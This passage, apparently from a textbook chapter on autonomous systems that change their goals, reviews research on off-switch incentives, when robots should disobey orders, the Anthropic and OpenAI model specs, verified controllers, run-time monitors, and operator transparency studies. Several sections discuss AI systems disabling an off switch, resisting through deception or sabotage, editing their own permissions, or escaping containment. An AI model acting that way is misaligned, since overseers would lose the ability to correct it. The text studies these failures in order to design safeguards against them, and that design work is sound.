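Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that could bypass its human supervisor would have a reason not to. Their robot is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, is uncertain. It has three options:

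- Act at once without letting her intervene, for a value of *U*.
- Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- Propose the action and wait. If she allows it, the value is *U*, and if she switches the robot off, the value is 0.

The designers built the robot to maximise value for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what she values. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action only when *U*, its value to her, is positive. Waiting for her decision is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value with every bad outcome replaced by 0. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better choice between acting at once and switching off. If the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible, waiting is strictly better.

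The same reasoning works for a vehicle that wants to depart from a command, with "keep to the command" in place of "switch off". Suppose its alternative is worth 10 with a probability of 0.6 and −30 with a probability of 0.4. Acting alone is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

Keeping to the command is worth 0. Now let the operator decide, and suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the alternative is good or bad. The value is

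0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 30 × e = 6 − 18e.

The proposal is worth 6 if the operator is never wrong and 4.2 if she is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Letting her decide is better than keeping to the command as long as her error rate, *e*, is below one third. If raising the matter reduces this value by 1, as in the previous section, her error rate must be below about 28 per cent for letting her decide to be better.

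Real operators may be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by making the probability that she allows the action

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. If β is 10, she allows the good alternative about 73 per cent of the time and the bad one about 5 per cent. The proposal is then worth about 3.8. She misses more than a quarter of the good opportunities, but those mistakes are the cheaper kind.

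If the human is unreliable enough, the robot does better without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is the robot's expected loss if her decisions were random.

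A robot that is certain about *U* learns nothing about it from the human's decision, so it will wait for her only if it believes she never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human first communicates her preferences. If she is only partly rational, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

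Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful actions to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Uncertainty beyond that increased its incentive to wait but reduced its value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

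### When the system's estimate is wrong

The previous section showed that an overconfident vehicle may act when it should ask. Suppose this vehicle puts the chance that the alternative is good at 0.9 when the true chance is 0.6, and the operator is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The vehicle then values acting alone at 6 and letting her decide at 5.4, so it leaves for the office building without asking. With the true chance, acting alone is worth −6 and letting her decide is worth 0.6.

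An estimate that is too low causes a failure that is harder to notice. If the vehicle puts the chance at 0.1 and the operator is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, it calculates that asking is worth −1.8, when the true value is 4.2, and so never tells the operator about the people in the building.

A fixed rule against overriding the operator prevents an overconfident vehicle from doing so wrongly, because the vehicle's estimate no longer determines who decides. The vehicle could still fail to report a finding it undervalues, so the designer might also require it to report certain findings, such as possible survivors, whatever value it assigns them.

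Bias can also affect the operator's error rate. If the vehicle reports that it is 90 per cent sure, she may give that figure too much weight. Sending her the thermal image lets her judge for herself, though a misleading image could lead her and the software to make the same mistake.

Another reason not to rely on the robot's calculation alone is that the off-switch game assumes the human decides only once, and that this decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. This could apply to a survey vehicle, which can also get information from its camera.

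### Learning when to disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extended the problem to a long series of orders. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how long it takes or how much ground it covers. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to infer the weights from her orders.

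Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the average extra value it achieves compared with following every order. They prove that, if the robot's model is correct, the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. If she does make mistakes, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and after enough orders it obeys only the ones that are right. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

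The result changes if the vehicle's model leaves out something the operator cares about. Suppose she keeps sending the vehicle on a longer route to avoid noise outside a hospital, but its model includes only time, fuel and area covered. The vehicle can't represent her reason, so it may treat the longer route as a mistake and drive past the hospital. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure whether noise matters should therefore include it.

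The robot's behaviour also depends on how it infers the weights. Maximum likelihood, a standard method, picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable. A robot using this method will follow her first order if some set of weights could make that order the best choice. Its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how often she makes mistakes. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property, so it may be riskier in practice.

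Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders. If many of them couldn't be right under any set of weights, the model is probably missing features, and the robot should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and didn't worsen the results of the others.

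These robots had an easier task than the survey vehicle because the human and the robot saw the same situation, each round was independent of the next, and the human's preferences never changed. In a real disaster, the operator may care most about the runway in the morning and about survivors in the afternoon. A vehicle that has learned from her morning orders could mistake her new orders for errors. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that designers should make them favour obedience until the robots' models are more reliable.

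### Disagreement in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude language models, published in January 2026, is similarly cautious. A model that disagrees with an instruction may raise concerns in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It should not resist through deception, sabotage, secretly doing worse work or evading shutdown.

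Suppose a user tells a programming agent to delete a failing software test. The agent could explain that the test has found a real fault, or refuse to delete it. It shouldn't leave the test in place and claim to have deleted it.

Anthropic's main argument is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or values without being able to detect them. People therefore need to be able to correct it even when it is confident. This is the problem of the biased estimate again, because a model with bad values could be just as sure of its judgement as one with good values. In its constitution, Anthropic accepts that a model that is right will sometimes have to give way to a person who is wrong. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and is not evidence that they always do.

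### Conflicts among constraints during a mission

Sometimes the system can't comply fully because its orders, rules and duties conflict. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, classify these conflicts by cause. Two rules may contradict each other, or rest on values that can't be compared on a common scale. Rules that don't contradict each other may still conflict in a particular situation because there isn't enough time, fuel or space to satisfy them all. Uncertainty can create a conflict or make it worse. Designers can find many contradictory rules before a mission, but they can't anticipate every situation.

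Jones and colleagues propose that a system should recognise that a conflict is new, identify its type, look for relevant information, compare possible responses, and then monitor whether the chosen one works. They use simulations of an uncrewed ship to illustrate what the system needs to know.

In one scenario, a ship with urgent orders to return to port is 20 nautical miles away from it when it learns that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles safely, and less if the search takes time. Over 1,000 simulated cases, a policy that weighed the rescue against the return could reach a reasonable balance, but it sometimes turned for home after spotting the sailor. Most people would find that unacceptable, because they treat rescue as a duty once they can see the person. A policy that could give up the search but never abandon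 a sailor it had spotted achieved nearly the same balance of rescues and returns.

So the survey vehicle may be right to object to an order to leave the office building if its camera detects a survivor just after the order is given, because the operator could not have known about the survivor when she gave it.

In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the uncrewed ship can reach only one in time. Precedence rules don't help it choose, because it has the same duty to all four. Jones and colleagues compared going to the nearest ship, going to the one with the highest likely ransom, and going where the uncrewed ship's arrival would save the most money on average. The last strategy, which took account of both the ransom and the chance of arriving in time, did best.

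In the scenario, a memo from the ship's commanders then reported that two of the merchant ships had water cannons to defend themselves. A strategy that ignored this information wasted the ship's help on vessels that didn't need it. The memo's source was a good reason to act on it, but Jones and colleagues ask whether a random social media post should have the same effect. A survey vehicle has even more reason to check its sources, since anyone who could send it a false report that the airport was closed could redirect it.

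In the last scenario, the ship has to choose between stopping a pirate attack and inspecting an unidentified object adrift in the shipping lane. It sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates, and then returns to the object. Looking for an action that satisfies both duties is often more useful than deciding which one matters more.

Jones and colleagues designed these scenarios to show why each kind of knowledge matters. They assumed the ship had the relevant knowledge, and they didn't ask people what they would want the ship to do. They consider goal reasoning a promising starting point, but note that existing systems don't choose their response according to the type of conflict.

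### A procedure for disputed commands

The following procedure combines the usual rule with these results. It is a proposal for designers, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Check the command.** Confirm who sent it, when, and whether that person has authority over this goal. Apply the precedence rules.
2. **Find the source of the disagreement.** The command may be out of date, it may conflict with another order or a constraint, or the system may have information the operator lacks. If the system only weighs the same facts differently, the case for objecting is weaker.
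3. **Look for a way to satisfy both sides.** Another vehicle, a short delay or a different order of tasks may remove the conflict.
4. **Object once, with evidence.** Tell the operator what the system has observed, what the command is likely to cost, what the alternative is and when it needs an answer.
5. **Keep her options open.** While waiting, carry out the parts of the command that are easy to reverse.
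6. **Accept her answer.** If she confirms the command, carry it out, unless doing so would break a hard constraint. In that case, decline, explain why and switch to a safe default such as stopping. Don't substitute another goal.
7. **If she doesn't answer, keep to the command.** Depart from it only if it has expired or its stated purpose no longer applies, and then choose only from alternatives she has approved in advance.
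8. **Record the dispute.** Keep the command, the objection, the answer and the outcome, so that the designer can estimate how often each side was right.

In the office building case, the vehicle confirms that the order to carry on is recent and comes from the right person. If the operator has already seen the thermal image, the vehicle drives to the airport. If the image didn't reach her, the vehicle sends it again and suggests that the second vehicle search the building, while it keeps driving towards the airport. If she repeats the order, it continues. After the mission, the record will show whether people were inside and whether she or the vehicle had judged the situation correctly.

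## Limits that no goal change may cross

If a vehicle may decline a confirmed order only to respect a hard constraint, its software must not be able to change those constraints. Suppose "stay off the runway" were an ordinary goal with a priority. The software might set the penalty for entering the runway at 30 and the value of a rescue on the far side at 40, then drive across while a relief flight was landing. A larger penalty would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

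A hard constraint instead rules out plans before the software compares them. In the notation of the first section, a goal *g* defines the set of states S_g in which a plan must end. The hard constraints define another set, H, which the vehicle must never leave. The permitted plans are

X_permitted = {x ∈ X_g | every state that x passes through is in H}.

When the system changes its goal, it replaces S_g but leaves H unchanged. If no permitted plan achieves the new goal, the system has to choose another goal, wait, or ask someone authorized to lift the constraint.

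Sifakis distinguishes what an agent can do (its capabilities) from what it is permitted to do (its authority). A survey vehicle can drive along the runway but has no authority to. Its authorised scope is the set of goals, actions and side effects that the operator has permitted. Adopting a new goal doesn't enlarge that scope, even if the goal lies outside it.

### Writing the rules for a vehicle

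The SDP keeps such rules in the automaton on each vehicle, below the layer that chooses goals, so a goal change reaches the automaton only as a new command. Engineers write a template in advance that sets where each behaviour may run and which observations make the vehicle switch behaviours. Software fills in the template to produce a specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for how facts may change over time. It then generates the automaton from that specification.

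In this notation, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", and ○ means "at the next step". So □◇*p* means that *p* keeps coming true, however long the system runs.

The SDP's specifications have the form

(env_start ∧ env_rules ∧ env_goals) → (sys_start ∧ sys_rules ∧ sys_goals).

If the environment behaves as assumed, the vehicle must behave as required. The assumptions and the requirements each have starting conditions, safety rules that restrict every step, and goals to be met repeatedly.

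A hypothetical survey vehicle observes two facts: *low* (its fuel is below the reserve) and *home* (it is at base, where it refuels). It has two behaviours, *survey* and *return*.

| | Assumed of the environment | Required of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬low | survey |
| Safety rules | □(home → ○¬low) | □(low → return); □¬(survey ∧ return) |
| Repeated goals | □◇¬low | □◇survey |

The environment's safety rule is the assumption that refuelling works, so a vehicle at base has enough fuel by the next step. Its repeated goal is the assumption that fuel never stays low for ever. The vehicle must return whenever fuel is low, must never run both behaviours at once, and must keep coming back to the survey.

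A program then searches for an automaton that meets the specification. Aha describes the method as a game between the robot and an adversary. The adversary chooses what the robot observes, within the assumptions, and the program looks for responses that satisfy the requirements whatever the adversary does. In this example, the responses are to survey when fuel isn't low and to return when it is.

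That automaton is correct but could behave badly. If fuel sloshes in the tank and the reading hovers around the reserve, the vehicle may turn for home, turn back to the survey and turn for home again. The designer could add a rule that a returning vehicle keeps going until it reaches base:

□((return ∧ ¬home) → ○return).

Now the program can't find an automaton, because the assumptions allow the fuel reading to recover without the vehicle ever getting home, and the vehicle could then never resume the survey. The designer has to replace □◇¬low with □◇(home ∨ ¬return), which assumes that the vehicle can't keep returning forever without reaching base.

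Failures like this are useful because they happen before the mission. The same search would expose a conflict between the low-fuel rule and the runway ban if the only route home crossed the runway.

### Health sensors and contingency behaviours

In the SDP, *low* would come from a health sensor. A health sensor is a yes-or-no condition that must hold before the vehicle pursues a goal, and it may combine several instrument readings. Aha's example is having enough fuel to reach the goal's location. If the condition fails, a contingency behaviour takes over. It may put the vehicle in a safe state, for instance by landing an aircraft, or try to correct the problem by returning to base to refuel.

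The exact condition matters. Suppose the airport is 6 kilometres from base, the search pattern is 12 kilometres long, and the vehicle has fuel for 20 kilometres. It would pass a test that checks only whether it can reach the airport, but the whole job, including the trip home, takes 24 kilometres. With a 2-kilometre margin, the vehicle has to leave the airport when it has fuel for 8 kilometres left. By then it has flown 6 kilometres of the pattern, or half the survey. Testing before departure whether it had fuel for the whole job would have shown that the survey needed two trips or a second vehicle.

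The reserve of 8 kilometres is right only for a vehicle 6 kilometres from base, and would strand one 10 kilometres away. The condition should therefore compare the remaining fuel with the distance to base and allow for detours.

Contingency behaviours also need limits. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but stopping on a runway may be more dangerous than driving off it. An aircraft can land, but not everywhere. The designer therefore has to choose a safe default for each area, and a fallback for when that default is no longer possible. For example, a vehicle that can't reach base might stop at the roadside and transmit its position.

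### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that the automaton's decisions satisfy the specification. This is stronger than evidence from test runs, because it covers every sequence of observations that the assumptions allow. But the guarantee applies to the facts as the automaton receives them, and those may be wrong. If the fuel gauge sticks at half full, *low* never becomes true, and the vehicle continues the survey until it runs out of fuel, with no broken rule in its log.

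A false assumption also voids the guarantee. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so if the base has run out of fuel, the whole formula is satisfied whatever the vehicle does. Generated automata usually don't exploit this, but they may have no transition for an observation that the assumptions rule out. Separate software should therefore check the assumptions during the mission and trigger a fixed response if one fails, such as stopping and reporting the problem.

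The logic also cannot express clock time. □◇survey requires the vehicle to return to the survey eventually, so returning next week would satisfy it. To enforce the noon deadline, the designer would have to add a timer as another observed fact or leave the deadline to the Mission Manager.

The proof also does not cover the software that carries out each behaviour. *Survey* is only a label in the automaton, so a vehicle can satisfy the formula with a fogged camera, or while surveying an empty airport when people are trapped in the office building. The guarantee covers how the vehicle pursues a goal, so someone still has to judge whether the goal is wise.

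Aha warns that guarantees become harder to give when a system learns during the mission. If the vehicle updates its own estimate of fuel consumption, a few easy kilometres downhill could lead it to lower its reserve. The rule would be unchanged, but the threshold for *low* would have dropped. A designer can prevent this by fixing a minimum reserve that learning can raise but never reduce.

### The cost of generating the automaton

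According to Aha, the work of generating an automaton grows with the square of the number of goals, which makes the method impractical for large robot teams. Doubling the goals from 10 to 20 would take about four times the work. The number of possible situations grows much faster, because each additional yes-or-no fact can double it. A vehicle with 10 such facts has up to 1,024 combinations. A joint specification for two such vehicles has up to 1,048,576, compared with a total of 2,048 for two separate specifications.

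This is why GRIM chooses each vehicle's mission before generating its automaton. Aha gives no timings, so the size of the saving is unclear.

Separate automata work well if the vehicles can act independently, for example by surveying opposite halves of the airport. If both must pass through a narrow gate, each could follow its own specification and still meet the other head-on. The designer then needs a joint specification for the gate or a rule that gives one vehicle priority.

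### A simple controller as a backstop

Engineers can't always write a specification for the part of the system that makes decisions. A planner may be too large to verify, and a neural network has no short list of rules to check. Sifakis says safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around one per 100 million hours of operation, which he considers impossible to achieve with current AI components.

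Run-time assurance reduces how much depends on a vehicle's complex controller. That controller drives the vehicle while a monitor checks for an approaching violation. If the monitor detects one, it hands control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. This backup doesn't need to complete the vehicle's task and may only be able to brake.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. At 10 metres a second, a vehicle that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs

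10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks its position every half second and the brakes take another half second to respond, the vehicle can travel 10 metres more. The monitor must therefore take over at least 35 metres from the runway. On wet grass, where braking might be only half as strong, it would need 60 metres. Like the SDP's guarantee, this one depends on an assumption about the world, and a faulty position reading would defeat it too.

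The two methods suit different parts of a system. The SDP generates the automaton that picks the vehicle's behaviours, so engineers can include both safety rules and a requirement to keep making progress. Run-time assurance lets them use almost any planner, including one that invents goals nobody foresaw, but it protects only the conditions that the monitor checks. A vehicle that stops 35 metres from the runway every few minutes is safe but may never finish its survey. Designers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller, which may otherwise immediately drive towards the runway again. If the stop were reported to the goal-reasoning layer, that layer could choose a different route or goal.

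### An agreed scope for language-model agents

Nobody can write a temporal-logic formula for every task that a user might give a language-model agent. Designers can still define what the agent may do along the way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, requires agents to work within a scope of autonomy that they and the user both understand. The scope covers:

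- which sub-goals the agent may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or using personal data
- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

The scope must also include a time limit, after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must stay within the same scope and obey any later order to stop. The agent must not hack, acquire resources, create sub-agents or engage in other high-risk activities unless its instructions explicitly authorise them.

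These rules come from the edition of 27 October 2025. OpenAI introduced the principles on scope and side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to these principles, though both mention unspecified minor edits.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes flights, a hotel near the meetings and local transport, with a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. The user can correct the proposal once instead of approving every booking. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that users confirm everything out of habit, and the approval figures in an earlier section support this warning.

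An agent may not leave its scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. It must ask for a wider scope instead. This rule would stop one of the survey team's vehicles from diverting to the office building unless the operator had already permitted such searches. If she didn't answer a request, people inside might have to wait for help. The rule has the same justification as a fixed rule against overriding the operator, but it makes the initial agreement more important. An operator in a disaster area should therefore authorise responses to likely emergencies before the vehicles leave.

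OpenAI also requires that a model pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and forbids it from treating self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as goals in themselves. Developers and users can't override this rule. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models are expected to fill in missing details on their own when instructions are incomplete. Some of those details will be sub-goals, and the boundary between a necessary sub-goal and an additional goal isn't always clear. If a model is asked to arrange a trip, booking a taxi from the airport is plainly part of the task, but joining an airline's loyalty scheme to get a cheaper fare is debatable.

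Within the agreed scope, the agent should still keep side effects small and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. If asked to clean up an inbox, it might archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run, in case the plan fails or someone shuts the agent down halfway through. OpenAI also wants its models to assume that their actions have real side effects unless told otherwise, even if the models appear to be in a simulation.

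### Instructions and enforced permissions

A scope written in ordinary language is an instruction that a model may misread. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The model may also lose access to an instruction. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, the software drops part of the history, which could include an early limit. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

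An enforced permission holds however the model interprets its instructions. If the agent's account has no right to delete files, any attempt to delete them fails. OpenAI recommends recording a scope partly as structured data, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and restrictions on each tool. Other software on the platform can then check and enforce those fields. Another field holds free text for limits that don't fit the others.

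The London trip shows how far enforcement can go. The enforced versions here are possible designs, not descriptions of OpenAI's product.

| Instruction | Enforced version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $4,000 | The payment service rejects anything over the remaining budget | The agent spends $3,900 on the wrong flights |
| Finish within 24 hours | The platform ends the session and withdraws access | The session ends with a flight booked but no hotel |
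| Use only the travel account | The agent receives no other login | The agent books with an unreliable seller through that account |
| Book only what the trip requires | None that is reliable, because the software would have to judge what is necessary | The agent adds services that the user doesn't want |

Enforced limits work best for amounts, times and access, and worst for purposes. A designer therefore needs written instructions to explain what the user is trying to achieve, and enforced permissions to limit the damage if the model misunderstands. Any instruction that would be disastrous if misread should also have an enforced limit, even a crude one. For example, the survey operator could tell an agent to avoid disrupting relief flights and also withhold the controls for the runway lights.

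An enforced permission works only if the agent can't change it. If a coding agent can edit the file that lists its permissions, or can read an administrator's password, the limit is only an instruction. OpenAI lists expanding permissions among the side effects an agent should minimise, but it is safer to keep permissions under an account the agent can't use. Even then, the enforcing software may contain faults, and language-model agents have sometimes found ways past barriers meant to contain them.

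### What to fix before a mission

The people responsible for a mission should settle the following points before the system starts:

1. **Permitted goals.** List the goals that the system may adopt by itself, those that need approval and those it may never adopt. Include likely emergencies.
2. **Hard constraints.** Write each one as a condition that software can test, such as "at least 35 metres from the runway", and name the person who may lift it.
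3. **Evidence.** Decide which sensor or record shows whether each condition holds, and what the system does if the reading is missing or implausible. For fuel, a missing reading should count as low.
4. **Assumptions.** List what must be true of the environment, such as fuel being available at base, and choose a response in case it stops being true.
5. **Safe defaults.** Choose what the system does when it can't continue, for each area and each type of vehicle. Check that the default needs no fuel, radio link or permission that the system may have lost.
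6. **Side effects.** Set limits on money, data and damage, and require approval for actions that nobody can undo.
7. **An end time.** Specify when the system's authority expires and how it should leave unfinished work.
8. **Enforcement.** Record whether each limit is an instruction, a software permission or a physical barrier. Make sure that the software that changes goals can't edit the permissions.
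9. **Delegation.** Pass the same limits, and any order to stop, to every vehicle or agent that receives part of the work.
10. **Conflicts.** Check that the system can satisfy all the hard constraints together, including on the way home with little fuel.

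## Telling the operator what changed and why

If the operator of the survey team has approved searches for survivors in advance, a vehicle may turn off towards the nearer office building without asking her. She still has to know about the change, because otherwise she may promise a relief flight a runway report by noon when no vehicle is on its way to the airport.

### The contents of a goal-change report

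To keep control through a goal change, the operator needs to know the old goal, the new goal, what triggered the change, what the system expects to result from it, and how to reverse it. A poor report would be:

    Vehicle 1: mission updated. Rerouting to optimise outcomes.

From this she can't tell whether the vehicle has changed its route or its goal, and she has no reason to think about the airport. A better report would be:

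    06:50   VEHICLE 1 CHANGED GOAL
    Was:    survey the airport by noon (not started)
    Now:    search the nearer office building for survivors
    Why:    thermal camera shows four person-sized warm shapes
    Expect: search ends about 08:00; airport survey ends about 12:20,
            20 minutes late
    Unsure: whether the shapes are people; whether a crew is inside
    Undo:   send RESUME AIRPORT (no time lost if sent before 07:00)

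If the operator knows that a rescue crew is already in the building, the "Unsure" line shows her that the vehicle lacks this information, and she can send it back with one command. The "Undo" line includes a time because the vehicle reaches the junction at seven, and turning back is harder after that. Some changes are only partly reversible. For example, if the vehicle had already left its only radio relay at the building, the report should include that.

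The "Why" line describes what the camera detected and leaves the judgement to the operator. Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones, which favours this wording over "Lives at risk: do not recall".

The rest of her screen has to change as well. If the status list still shows "Airport: Vehicle 1", she may rely on it after the message has scrolled away. The list should show the airport survey as delayed, with no vehicle working on it.

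### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far the operator can see what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sorts this information into three levels:

- **Level 1:** the system's current state, goals and plans.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
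- **Level 3:** its projections, including the likely outcome, the chance of success and any uncertainty.

The levels of the SAT model follow Mica Endsley's older account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands them and predicts what will happen next. Each of Endsley's stages builds on the one before, but a designer can leave out a SAT level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

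In the report above, "Now" belongs to level 1, "Why" to level 2, and "Expect" and "Unsure" to level 3. "Was" and "Undo" have no obvious place in the original model. A level 1 display could show the new goal accurately without showing that it had replaced another. Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, similarly criticize the model for not covering how to highlight changes in a situation.

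*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews research on the model and extends it so that information also passes from the human to the machine. For example, if a planner shows that it has considered three constraints, an operator who knows that one no longer matters can tell it to ignore that constraint and plan again.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

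The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated ground robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. It changes its goals according to what it thinks the squad is doing, so its teammates may find its behaviour hard to follow. Soldiers under fire won't stop to enter new orders on a screen, so Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, designed the robot to work from what it observes and overhears. If a soldier shouts "Incoming mortar", the software proceeds as follows:

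1. A language interpreter, which covers a limited range of military phrases, turns the shout into facts: there is an enemy who has a mortar and has fired it.
2. An explanation generator combines these facts with the robot's other observations and infers what each teammate has done.
3. A plan recogniser compares those actions with a library of known plans and returns the goal of the closest match, such as taking cover.
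4. A goal selector chooses a goal for the robot that fits the squad's goal.
5. A planner works out the robot's actions.

The robot may therefore abandon its route and seek cover without having detected a shell itself. A mistake at any of the first three steps could give it the wrong goal. The plan recogniser might confuse a squad spreading out to search with one that is retreating. The recogniser's prediction also goes back to the explanation generator, which uses it to infer the soldiers' actions faster. If the prediction is wrong, the generator could infer actions that seem to confirm it.

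The robot's display shows soldiers what the robot has inferred they are doing. If the display shows a retreat while the squad is resting, a soldier can see why the robot has turned round and that it has made a mistake. At level 2, the display adds the strongest motive behind the robot's current action, such as saving time or resources. At level 3, it adds the robot's predicted resource use and arrival time. Another setting shows uncertainty, for example with a larger, fainter area around a hazard whose exact position is unknown.

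### What the experiments found

In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had 60 people watch a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each person used four displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three levels with uncertainty.

When the display showed all three levels without uncertainty, people understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better than when it showed only levels 1 and 2. They also trusted the robot more, and their workload didn't differ between displays. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. According to the 2018 review, the effect sizes (η²) were 0.061 for understanding and 0.097 for trust, so the choice of display accounted for roughly 6 and 10 per cent of the variation in those scores.

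The robot's predictions, rather than the icon for its motive, helped participants understand its reasons better. Perhaps a motive such as "save resources" means little until people see how much the robot expects to use. But the participants only had to monitor the robot, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have stopped it from pursuing a bad goal.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would reject bad advice. College students directed a team of simulated unmanned vehicles, and for every mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. The survey operator is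 in the same position as these students when she knows about a rescue crew that the vehicle has no data on.

Bhaskara reports the students' decision rates for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the basic one. The basic display's rates and the last column are calculated from those figures.

| Display | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong one | Correct decisions overall |
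|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Giving the reasons helped operators decide both when the recommendation was right and when it was wrong. Showing the uncertainty helped mainly when it was wrong. Neither workload nor response time increased.

These rates can make the difference between a question worth asking and one that isn't. The earlier formula for the value of asking, in which *p* is the chance that the operator wants the change and *r* is the share of bad proposals she rejects, assumed that she approves every good one. If she approves only a share *a* of them, asking is worth

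10ap − 30(1 − r)(1 − p) − 1.

With *p* at five in eight, as in the experiment, asking is worth −1.3 if the vehicle sends only the plan, 0.7 if it adds reasons, and 2.4 if it adds reasons and uncertainty. A vehicle that can send only the plan would therefore do better to keep its old goal. The costs are invented, and students choosing between two plans may not behave like a disaster operator, but the comparison shows that a few lines of text can determine whether asking is worthwhile.

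Other studies disagree about how much to show. Stowers and colleagues repeated Mercado's experiment with a modified display. Performance was again best when the display included uncertainty, but this time participants took longer to decide. According to Bhaskara, participants also rated that display the least usable, although Stowers and colleagues didn't report whether the difference was significant.

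Wright and colleagues found that one extra detail could undo most of the benefit of an explanation. In their simulation, people guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer bad recommendations than when it gave none. When it also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, the improvement largely disappeared. The age was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared.

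People in that experiment reported the least trust in the version that led to the best decisions, so a designer who chose among the three versions by reported trust would have rejected the best one. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the explanations seemed to do more harm than good. People who described themselves as prone to rely on machines performed worse than others when RoboLeader gave explanations.

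Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't rule out an effect, because an average over very different displays can hide good ones, and the experiments above alone used icons, sentences, charts and probabilities. But the result is a reason to doubt that showing more information will help by itself.

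In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about uninhabited vehicles. A more transparent display made them faster and more accurate, and reduced their perceived workload. Some participants also received a prompt to take their time and check carefully whenever their trust was inappropriate, but this didn't improve their accuracy. The system is therefore likely to help the survey operator more by naming a specific doubt, such as whether a crew is already in the building, than by giving a general warning to check the proposal.

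### Rationing messages

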